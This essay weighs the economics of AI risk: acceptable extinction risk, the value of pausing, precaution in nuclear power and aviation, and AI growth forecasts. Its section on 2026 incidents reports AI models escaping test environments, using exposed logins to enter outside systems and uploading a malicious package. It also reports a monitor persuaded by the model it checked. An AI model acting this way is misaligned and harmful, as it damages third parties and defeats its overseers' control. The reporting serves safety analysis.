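(1 − *d*) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

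The largest acceptable risk is therefore

*d** = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

Welfare here means the total for everyone alive now or later, with the future discounted. Jones uses figures for the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. He assumes that consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI and 10 percent with it, and that the discount rate and the death rate together reduce the weight of the future by 2 percent a year.

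The simplest case is γ = 1, where doubling consumption always adds the same amount of welfare. If today's consumption counts as 1, yearly welfare is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption. With growth at a rate *g*, total welfare per person alive at the start is

6/0.02 + *g*/0.02²

This gives 350 without AI and 550 with it, so someone with these preferences would accept up to a 36 percent chance (1 − 350/550) of human extinction for the sake of faster growth. Jones's table has 35 percent because he used a γ of 1.01.

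With γ at 2, yearly welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. However rich people become, it can never exceed 7, and it is already 6 today. Total welfare is

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + *g*)

Total welfare is then 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, and the largest acceptable risk falls to 4.9 percent, as in Jones's table. Jones also considers a singularity in which consumption becomes infinite overnight. Total welfare would rise only to 350, so the largest acceptable risk would still be just 7.1 percent.

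| Largest acceptable risk of extinction | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 percent growth and lives twice as long | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and lives twice as long | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Jones also works out how long people should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. They should stop when a year of life becomes worth 10/1 = 10 years of consumption. With γ at 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should never start, because a year of life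 is already worth more than 10/2 = 5 years of consumption. A difference of one percentage point in the yearly risk, far smaller than the range of expert opinion, can therefore change the answer from 40 years to none.

### Why longer lives change the answer

The lower half of the table assumes that AI cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, total welfare with AI rises from 341.7 to 458.0. The largest acceptable risk becomes 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent.

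Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, but each extra year of life is worth about as much as the one before. People can therefore reasonably risk much more for a cure for ageing than for a bigger house.

In this part of the model, Jones finds that caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk when AI doesn't lengthen lives, but can raise it above 90 percent when AI does. The second result is odd because longtermists usually want to take fewer risks with humanity's future. It arises because the population is larger when people live longer, and Jones adds up everyone's welfare. In a simpler example with the same number of births each year, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, so someone who only counts total welfare would accept a 50 percent chance of extinction to get it.

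Jones points out that the model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse and would want lower limits than those in the table.

### Now, later or never

Jones's limits are also easy to misread because they are based on a comparison between using AI now and never using it. But most supporters of a pause want to use AI later, when it is safer.

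Adding the option of a one-year wait to Jones's equations changes the conclusion considerably. If γ is 2, AI would raise growth to 10 percent, and the risk today is 4 percent, then the risk is below the limit of 4.9 percent and adopting AI now is better than never adopting it. But waiting is better still if a year of safety work would cut the risk below about 3.9 percent. If AI would also double life expectancy, the risk would have to fall below about 3.4 percent, because more people would die during the wait. A serious safety programme seems easily capable of either reduction, though nobody knows how fast the risk would fall.

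Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model by adding the option of a pause and allowing for growth that doesn't depend on AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Such calculations are also easy to get wrong. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for choosing the best pause, and in the corrected version, waiting was sometimes best.

Spending on safety can also lower the risk. In a January 2025 draft on how much to spend, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large.

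In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at about $10 million, the official American figure. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it could be justified. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations don't count.

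That is ten times the share of world output that Ord once suggested spending on existential risk. In a country with a GDP of $100,000 per person, spending 1 percent a year for twenty years costs $20,000 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the money is well spent as long as it lowers everyone's chance of dying by at least 0.2 percentage points. But nobody knows whether it would, since safety researchers may not be able to use that much money well. Still, the calculation suggests that even people who don't care about the very distant future have reason to spend heavily on AI safety.

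### Pausing science as a whole

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy weighs the income and health that science in general brings against a possible "time of perils", when new discoveries make catastrophes more likely. Clancy estimates this danger using forecasts from a tournament on existential risk, and first calculates the returns without extinction, then includes it.

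The following rough calculation, which uses Jones's values instead of Clancy's, shows when a one-year pause in science would pay. Suppose the pause leaves everyone 1 percent poorer in every later year. At a discount rate of 2 percent, that costs each person about half a year's consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and a person consumes $40,000 a year, a life is worth 250 years of consumption. Suppose also that the time of perils is about to begin and will never end, so that the pause spares people one year of it. The pause is then worthwhile if the danger in that year is above

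0.5 ÷ 250 = 0.2 percent

Medical progress raises this threshold, because a pause also delays new treatments. The risk of extinction lowers it, to 0.02 percent if the danger is entirely one of extinction and losing all future generations would be ten times as bad as losing everyone alive.

The calculation changes if science eventually ends the time of perils, perhaps by inventing better defences against disease. A pause would then delay both the start and the end of the danger, so people would spend just as long in it. Clancy reviews evidence that science might end the danger, in which case it could be better to speed up science and get through the danger sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same reasoning in their model of state risk.

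### Bostrom's risky operation

In 2003 Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) asks what would be best for people who are already alive, and leaves future generations for later work. It compares building superintelligence to having a risky operation for a fatal disease, since most of these people would otherwise die within a few decades.

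The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it at once then increases life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone is above

1 − 40/1,400 = 97 percent

This number is high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 percent. The number also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, as Jones's limits do.

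Bostrom's results on when to launch are more useful. Suppose people lose about 1 in 40 of their number each year from ordinary causes, and safety work reduces the AI risk *P* by a constant percentage each year. It is worth waiting as long as

yearly fall in *P* > (1 − *P*)/40 − 1/1,400

People should wait to launch superintelligence as long as safety work saves more lives than the delay loses. If the risk falls by 10 percent of its level each year, they should launch when it reaches about 19 percent. The wait is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and more than nine years if it starts at 50 percent. The tables in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the same waits.

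The best delay before launching AI is short if safety work progresses either very quickly or hardly at all. If the starting risk is 50 percent and safety work makes no progress, it is best to launch immediately. But if people also discount the future by 3 percent a year, it is best never to launch, because the extra centuries count for much less.

People would also disagree about the launch date. By the same rule, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want to launch once the risk falls to about 48 percent, while someone who expects to live another 60 should wait until it falls to 13 percent. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date is earlier.

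He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing before using it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. The best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years, and its length should depend on how the system does in safety tests.

This argument for a late pause is much stronger than a simple appeal to keep going. But it assumes that developers can build a superintelligence and safely leave it undeployed. The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 were unreleased, so a model can be dangerous before it is launched. Bostrom himself warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

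The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, called this kind of accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. Häggström was 58 and worried that AI would keep him from reaching 65, so he was one of the people whose interests Bostrom was trying to serve. Someone can accept all of Bostrom's equations and still object if they think the risk is high and a few years of safety work would greatly reduce it. In Bostrom's tables, a starting risk of 80 percent that falls by 10 percent a year justifies a wait of nearly 14 years.

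### Models of a slowdown

Two models from late 2026 give a more detailed account of what a slowdown would achieve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) combines the danger of having powerful AI with the danger of rapid jumps in its abilities. In this model, both dangers fall as researchers learn more about safety. A pause would stop the jumps immediately, while the danger from existing systems would continue but gradually shrink.

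The main example assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. Three quarters of that hazard comes in the second half of the rise in AI's abilities, which takes three months at full speed. One year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to 36 percent of its original value. If developers paused at the halfway point to do that research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 51 percent, not counting the danger during the pause itself. The example shows why the timing of a pause could matter so much.

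A partial slowdown may delay advanced AI less than people expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for how long AI takes to reach a given level when developers devote a smaller share of their growing resources to making it more capable. Suppose progress is proportional to these resources, which grow 2.7-fold each year, and a milestone is two years away. Halving the share delays the milestone by only about seven months, because growth soon makes up for the cut. Developers would have to keep reducing the share, or limit resource growth, to delay it much longer.

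### Why the answers differ

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with Jones about what a rich society should do, although their work can be read as a case for speed and his as a case for caution. In both models, when γ is above 1, people who are already comfortable should give up a lot of consumption to avoid extinction. Jones concludes that they should turn down most gambles on AI, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that growth is safe because people will turn down such gambles once they are rich enough. Their optimism about growth therefore depends on society being as cautious as Jones recommends.

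The models differ more about what people should do today. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the best policy is to spend nothing on safety until around 2049, while in Jones's model it is usually to spend at least 1 percent of GDP now. One important reason is that the models make different assumptions about how much the first dollars achieve. In the simulation, β is 2, so giving up the first 1 percent of consumption lowers the hazard rate by only 2 percent of its level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a different formula would make early spending worthwhile without changing the long-run result. If the first dollars achieve as much as effective altruists think, there is no reason to wait until 2049.

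The answer depends even more on what makes people safer. If safety comes from wealth or from technology in general, growth brings it sooner. If it comes from research on a particular danger, people need enough time to do that research before the danger arrives. The second seems much closer to the truth for AI. A country that became twice as rich next year could hire more alignment researchers, but they would still need time to find out what works. Faster AI progress might speed up their research too, so the risk depends largely on whether safety work speeds up as much as the danger does.

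### Races, misuse and neglect

All of these models calculate what one sensible decision-maker should do, but in a race no one decides alone. Suppose two companies both accept Jones's risk limit of 4.9 percent, but each expects the other to launch at a risk of 10 percent. Either company might then launch first at 8 percent, believing this made the world safer. If they could trust each other, both would wait. Making the companies richer doesn't solve this problem, and faster progress may leave them less time to reach an agreement.

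Misuse doesn't fit the models well either, because they link the danger to how advanced the best technology is, or how fast it is improving. A dangerous tool may become more dangerous long after its invention, as it gets cheaper and more people can use it. Terrorists could still use it after newer technologies arrive. This weakens the argument that faster growth means less time in danger, unless growth also produces a defence. It also weakens the case for a simple pause, because existing tools would keep spreading while developers waited.

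The most serious omission is the possibility that governments won't respond even when they can afford to. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the world spends much more on existential safety than Ord's $100 million a year, if the total includes the cost of regulation and work that also prevents smaller disasters. Even so, actual spending is probably still far below the optimal level in Jones's model. The United States is already one of the richest countries in history, so if wealth alone produced enough caution, it should have begun to do so by now.

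## Does precaution work for a risk that cannot be undone?

Many governments have adopted the precautionary principle, which is supposed to make them cautious about rare disasters in a way that wealth alone has not. How much caution it requires depends on which version people mean.

The weak version of the precautionary principle is that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. More than 175 countries accepted this in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing not to put off cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage just because scientists weren't yet certain. The strong version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. A group of 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists issued a well-known statement along these lines in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin.

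Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, point out that the strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid transformative AI for the foreseeable future, because every revolutionary technology carries some risk. They object less to the European Union's version, in which officials weigh the cost of regulating against the cost of failing to regulate. The progress movement mainly objects to the strong version, and to moderate rules that turn into it over time.

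### The case for trying things first

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, prefers permissionless innovation, with courts, product recalls and consumer protection law dealing with any harm afterwards. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that governments should treat most AI this way.

Refusing a new technology can also kill people. Omegaven, a nutritional fluid, helps protect babies with digestive problems from liver disease. It took 14 years to win approval from the Food and Drug Administration, despite dramatic early evidence that it worked, and Scott Alexander estimates that hundreds to thousands of babies died in the meantime. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that old hazards keep hurting people if nobody tries anything new. The libertarian magazine Reason applies this argument to AI, which might reduce many existing dangers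 through better drugs and self-driving cars.

Regulators have little reason to count these victims. In the early 1980s, an FDA team was ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. He thought a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong, and nobody would have blamed him for the patients who had to wait.

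It is also impossible to prove in advance that something is safe. Wildavsky observed that people who must know how everything will turn out before they act can't act at all. Thierer adds that regulators who try to list every danger beforehand will miss the ones nobody has thought of.

Finally, rules tend to outlast the reasons for them. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, which found that the American government had never updated 68 percent of its regulations. An old rule can still be a good one, so the figure proves less than he suggests. The history of medical ethics boards is better evidence. According to the physician Simon Whitney, they worked well for almost 25 years, until a patient died in a 1998 study and a federal official shut down research at Johns Hopkins and about a dozen other centres. The boards then became so fearful that one wanted patients to read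 a four-page consent form during a heart attack.

Thierer allows exceptions. In 2022 he accepted extreme precautions against harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and thought killer robots qualified. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he gives a similar list but joins the items with "and" instead of "or". This matters for AI because a superintelligence that nobody could switch off would qualify if irreversible harm is enough, but might not qualify until too late if the harm must also be highly probable and immediate. Demanding proof of danger before restricting a technology has the same flaw as demanding proof of safety before allowing it, since nobody may be able to provide either proof.

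### Nuclear power

In the same interview, Thierer calls nuclear power the "ultimate example" of a technology that precaution destroyed. That is an exaggeration, since nuclear power still supplies about 10 percent of the world's electricity, but people in the 1950s expected far more from it.

Crawford (2021) reviewed a detailed version of this argument, Jack Devanney's book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*. Reactors became cheaper through the 1950s and 1960s as companies built more of them. Around 1970, American construction costs began to rise steeply. Devanney blames the ALARA rule, which requires radiation exposure to be "as low as reasonably achievable". He argues that, in practice, regulators consider a precaution reasonable as long as nuclear power still costs about as much as its competitors. Any saving lets them demand more precautions, so nuclear power can never become the cheaper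 option.

Regulators also changed the rules during construction. The builders of the Sequoyah plant started in 1968 and expected to finish in 1973 for $300 million. A government study in 1974 found 23 changes that had forced them to rebuild or add something. The plant opened in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1973 and 1981, so inflation explains only a small part of the increase.

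Some precautions were absurd. After a forklift in Idaho leaked slightly radioactive water along a road, workers dug up half a mile of the road. The contractor then repaved it with local slag that was more radioactive than the material they had removed.

Winter and Bullock write that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear power could have saved. As a rough illustration, suppose coal smoke kills 20 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing coal with one reactor would save 160 lives a year. A hundred such reactors would save 320,000 lives over 20 years. The actual total depends on how many reactors companies would have built, and whether those reactors would have replaced coal or something cleaner.

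Regulation may not be the whole explanation. South Korea could still build reactors for about $2.50 per watt in 2013, while American costs were two to three times as high. Some other countries and the US Navy have also adopted ALARA but apply it more sensibly, so the rule alone can't account for the difference. Devanney also blames an industry with little competition and too much paperwork. Crawford would have liked more on the power companies, many of which are regulated monopolies and may have guaranteed profit margins. *Why British nuclear flopped*, in Works in Progress, recounts how Britain opened the world's first full-scale nuclear power station in 1956 and its programme also failed, so American regulators can't be the only cause.

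Even if Devanney is right, his argument relies on people being able to survive nuclear accidents. He counts three major accidents in fewer than 15,000 reactor-years, although the industry had promised less than one in a million reactor-years. He wants the industry to admit that accidents will happen and explain that they are bad but bearable. This is sensible for reactors, because coal smoke kills far more people than reactor accidents do, but nobody can promise that losing control of a superintelligence would be bearable.

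### Aviation

Airlines also operate under very strict rules. Regulators must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, and they license pilots and mechanics. Yet air travel has grown enormously since the 1970s and fatal crashes have become much rarer, so an industry can grow under strict regulation.

Devanney thinks the nuclear industry should learn from aviation. Airliners carry flight recorders so investigators can find out why a plane crashed. Pilots can report dangerous incidents anonymously, and regulators go easier on those who report their own mistakes. An aircraft maker can fly a prototype before regulators give the design final approval.

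The American nuclear regulator makes this kind of learning much harder. When the company NuScale designed a small reactor, government advisers worried that boron, which helps control the reaction, might not flow back into the core in an emergency. NuScale's computer models didn't convince them. A test reactor could have settled the question, but Devanney complains that a company can't build one without a licence, and can't get the licence until it has answered all such questions.

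Aviation has been only a partial success. Thierer cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who argues that regulation held back more advanced aircraft. Today's airliners are no faster than those of 1970. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of rules matters less than whether people can test designs and learn from failures. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, and everyone else can use what investigators learn to make flying safer.

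### Why AI could be different

Thierer acknowledges Bostrom's view that "our approach to existential risks cannot be one of trial-and-error". People could change building codes after cities burned, but an existential catastrophe might leave nobody able to make such changes.

AI can also spread faster than people can correct it. After the toxic medicine of 1937 went on sale, inspectors visited pharmacies, doctors and patients and recovered about 95 percent of what the company had made. Over 4,000 people might have died if they hadn't recovered it. Once thousands of people have downloaded an AI model, no inspector can collect all the copies. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) argues against trying to control AI because digital code is hard to contain. But that difficulty is just as much of a problem for his own approach, which relies on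 product recalls.

Some scholars go further and treat extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent an extinction, for example by stopping a pandemic, so going without it also risks an infinite loss. Their reply is good, but the case for waiting doesn't depend on treating extinction as an infinite loss.

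### What waiting is worth

Suppose an AI system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. A safe system brings benefits of 100 in each of two periods, while launching a dangerous one causes a permanent loss of 1,000. People can launch the system now, never launch it, or wait one period while tests show whether it is safe.

| | If it is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
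|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 200 | −1,000 | 80 |
| Never launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then launch only if safe | 100 | 0 | 90 |

Launching now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since 80 is more than zero. Waiting is better still, because it gives up expected benefits of 90 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 100. Economists use the term "option value" for the advantage of keeping a choice open.

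This result depends on the loss being permanent. If people could switch off a dangerous system after losing only 100, launching now would be worth 170, and launching and learning from experience would be much better. Permissionless innovation works well for most products because people can stop the losses in this way.

It also depends on how much people learn while they wait. If tests catch a share *s* of dangerous systems and never reject a safe one, then

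value of waiting = 90 − 100 × (1 − *s*)

Waiting beats launching now only if *s* is above 90 percent. If the possible loss is 2,000 instead of 1,000, launching now is worse than never launching. Waiting is then worthwhile if *s* is above 55 percent.

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to act without adopting strict rules yet. They would spend almost any amount of money on expert staff, better information and flexible legal powers, because these take years to build. IFP applies the same reasoning to international cooperation, where it recommends creating "option value". It wants the United States and China to write joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and prepare ways to check that both follow them. Anthropic also called in June 2026 for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

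The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants to go further. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world could prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A delay that long would give researchers much more time to learn, but people would also lose many more years of benefits.

The American government has considered a stricter approach too. The Civitas Institute says that in May 2026 the White House was weighing a review of AI models before their release, and that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, suggested a process like the FDA's. The order that President Trump signed soon afterwards made the evaluations voluntary.

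### The costs of a pause

Supporters of progress reply that people will die while everyone waits. The example already includes this loss, as the benefits missed in the first period, but the answer depends on its size. If a safe system brought benefits of 120 per period instead of 100, launching now would be worth 116 and waiting would be worth 108.

A temporary pause might also become permanent, which is a reasonable fear after what happened to nuclear power. If there is a chance *k* that the government never allows the system even after it proves safe, the value of waiting falls from its original 90 to 90 × (1 − *k*). Launching now is better if *k* is above about 11 percent.

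A deadline could help keep an AI pause temporary, but politicians could later extend it. Under the 1938 drug law, for example, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA failed to reply within 60 days. Congress removed that protection in 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad.

Another objection is that control would require surveillance. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some future invention could devastate civilisation unless governments had much stronger powers to prevent it. He suggests these powers might have to include worldwide surveillance, though he acknowledges its dangers. Thierer argues that such a system would miss some laboratories and could create a permanent tyranny. Maxwell Tabarrok makes a similar case in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, but he conceded in the discussion that Bostrom had offered a reason for surveillance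 rather than a final verdict on it.

The surveillance objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a short pause. Training a leading model currently takes an enormous data centre, so inspectors could monitor such centres without monitoring everybody. But computing gets cheaper over time, so a ban that lasted decades might have to cover ordinary computers.

The last reply is that rivals would continue. Thierer notes that the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly developed them on a massive scale. Yet the world's stock of nuclear weapons has fallen from over 63,000 in the 1980s to below 14,000. He doubts that treaties caused the whole decline, because nuclear weapons are expensive and difficult to make. The same is true of advanced AI chips, so an agreement to limit them may be easier to enforce than one on biological weapons.

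### What happened when AI systems broke out

If people can catch and correct AI failures before they become serious, there is less need to wait. Several incidents in 2026 provide some evidence on whether they can, but it is mixed.

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July operated unchecked on the internet for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). They used exposed logins to get into at least four public services. The delay in stopping them supports the case for stronger protections in advance, because a more capable system could do a lot of damage in four days.

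The company's response supports learning by trial and error. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training, stronger barriers between its models and the internet, and wider monitoring. Staff now aim to get an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If they can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. Monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, which a large company can afford.

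Anthropic looked for similar problems and reported in July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the connection open. A second search in August found a fourth case, from January. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, which is strong evidence against relying on people to catch every failure quickly.

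In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic first thought its models had simply believed they were in a simulation, but after a closer look it concluded that they had dismissed good evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

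Other findings were more reassuring. The models kept to their assigned tasks, did not try to hide what they had done and did not work together. New monitors that can block a model's actions would reliably have caught this behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst case because it too accepted the model's arguments about a simulation. A monitor that can be persuaded by the model it checks is a poor defence against a superintelligence.

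Later models also behaved better. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. At 30 percent per attempt, ten independent attempts would still have a 97 percent chance of producing at least one such action. Anthropic is also unsure how well simulation results apply to the real world.

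Better internet barriers won't always be enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

OpenAI's safety policy already called for halting development of a model with critical hacking abilities until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In July, experts suggested in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) that the company might have crossed that threshold. In August, OpenAI said that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the critical level. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of safety, but continued other work.

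OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and then resumed, which partly answers the fear that a pause must last forever. But a company has strong commercial reasons to resume that a government agency may lack. The episode also shows the weakness of voluntary promises. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its policy, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary.

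## What growth figures and asset prices say about AI

How much people lose by waiting and how long they have to prepare both depend on how fast AI changes the economy. Cowen expects AI to raise growth only slightly, while some economists think it could raise growth more than tenfold. Cowen has also argued that people who expect doom should bet on it in financial markets.

### Half a percentage point

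In May 2026 Cowen forecast that AI would raise American growth from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent, not to the 20 or 40 percent that some people in Silicon Valley predict. His reason, according to *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026), is that 40 to 50 percent of the economy, including government, higher education, health care and non-profits, will adjust very slowly. The description of his talk in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) attributes the limit to "human bottlenecks".

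An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would make Americans about 16 percent richer after 30 years than they would otherwise be. Cowen thinks it would also keep the $39 trillion national debt manageable.

Slow institutions can't explain such a low forecast by themselves. If half of the economy kept growing at 2 percent and AI pushed the other half to 10 percent, total growth would start at 6 percent. It would fall later if the slow half took up a growing share of spending, as Cowen expects. But for total growth to start at only 2.5 percent, the fast half could grow by no more than 3 percent. Cowen must therefore expect AI to face obstacles in the fast half too.

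### Automating 90 percent of the work

Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch, debated these obstacles in Asterisk in 2023. Clancy doubted that AI would cause explosive growth. He argued that a century and a half of extensive automation had not made growth accelerate, and that the tasks machines can't do tend to hold back the rest.

Suppose a clinic treats patients in ten steps, each with the same number of staff, who can handle 100 patients a day. AI takes over nine of the steps and can do them for 10,000 patients a day. The clinic still treats only 100, because every patient has to go through the tenth step. It can treat more only if staff from the automated steps move to the last one. If a share *m* of them move and do the work equally well, then

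patients treated per day = 100 × (1 + 9*m*)

If none of the staff move, automating 90 percent of the work doesn't let the clinic treat more patients. It treats 190 patients if a tenth of the staff move and 1,000 if they all do. Licences and long training could keep *m* low for years, which is the best argument for Cowen's forecast. But a 16 percent gain over 30 years would mean fewer than 2 percent of the staff had moved. His forecast is more plausible if AI automates much less than 90 percent of tasks.

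If the clinic automated the last step too, it could treat 10,000 patients. Besiroglu's case for explosive growth is about this situation, in which AI can replace people at almost everything.

### How growth could explode

Economists often define explosive growth as at least 30 percent a year. In an ordinary economy, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because the number of workers barely changes. If machines can do all the work, buying more of them also adds workers. Growth then depends on how quickly the machines pay for more machines:

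yearly growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

If people reinvest 40 percent of output, each dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, and 10 percent of machines wear out each year, the economy grows by 30 percent a year. If they reinvest 25 percent and each dollar of machines produces only 50 cents, the economy grows by 2.5 percent, the same as in Cowen's forecast. So even complete automation would lead to explosive growth only if the machines were also cheap and productive.

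*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reviews research on how AI could speed up growth by helping to produce new ideas. In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, automating research has the same effect as making the population grow faster. Under some conditions, output becomes infinite in a finite time, though tasks that nobody can automate may prevent this.

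Besiroglu and two co-authors studied research on computer vision, where computers account for a much larger share of the research effort than in older fields. They estimated that if all research relied on computers to the same degree, the economy would grow three to eight times as fast. Growth of 2 percent a year would become 6 to 16 percent, which is far above Cowen's forecast but below explosive growth.

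Later in 2023, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, and concluded that explosive growth was plausible once AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be very confident of it. Erdil has since argued that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary jobs, not research. The two later co-founded Mechanize, which wants to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

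### The figures so far

American output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the latest year. That is well within the normal range, and a single year's figure can't show how much of the rise came from AI.

Investment is growing faster. The Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs, which puts AI investment at 1.8 percent of American GDP in 2026 and expects 2.8 percent in 2028. Investment in earlier technologies peaked at 2 to 5 percent. Companies are therefore investing as if AI were comparable to the railways, and their spending is far below the 40 percent of output in the example of explosive growth.

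Spending on data centres counts towards GDP whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. Some people subtract this spending from recent growth and conclude that the economy would otherwise hardly be growing. Yglesias objects that the workers and materials would have gone to other uses.

Most economists expect something between Cowen's forecast and explosive growth. In a 2023 survey of European economists that Chow and colleagues cite, 64 percent thought AI would raise world growth to 4–6 percent over the next decade, though many commented that they expected a smaller increase. The other 36 percent expected no change. Economists in a survey described in InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) broadly agreed that AI would reshape the economy but disagreed sharply about how much.

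AI has changed research faster than it has changed the economy. A system that solves a famous math problem adds almost nothing to that year's GDP, and the new machines or medicines that follow may take years to arrive.

### Whether slow growth means less danger

Bottlenecks hold back growth much more than harm, because a hacker needs only one way in, whereas a clinic needs all ten steps to work. The hospitals and government offices that most need better defences are also in the slow half of the economy Cowen describes.

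Slow adoption gives people more time to notice some problems, but it offers little protection against a misaligned superintelligence, which would first appear inside an AI company, and these companies adopt AI faster than anyone. If AI research made up 1 percent of the economy and doubled its output in a year, GDP would rise by only an extra 1 percent. Growth could therefore look quite ordinary until shortly before a catastrophe. If Erdil is right, a warning is a little more likely, because widespread automation of ordinary jobs would show up in growth figures.

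### Shorting the market

Cowen has argued that anyone worried about existential risk from AI should be short the market. An investor shorts a share by borrowing and selling it, in the hope of buying it back for less. Cowen listed ten common replies that he considers wrong, at least in the simple form people give them. One is that people shouldn't have to gamble. Cowen answers that shorting is a hedge for someone who expects a disaster. Others are that nobody knows when the world will end, and that money will be useless when it does.

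He renewed the challenge in September 2026, and Yglesias answered that people worried about AI mostly expect it to boom first. They had advised Yglesias to buy shares in the chip company Nvidia or get a job at Anthropic that paid partly in shares. Some recommended options that pay off if the whole stock market rises rapidly. Yglesias wrote that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. But he found it a little embarrassing that their advice was so hard to tell apart from the optimists' advice.

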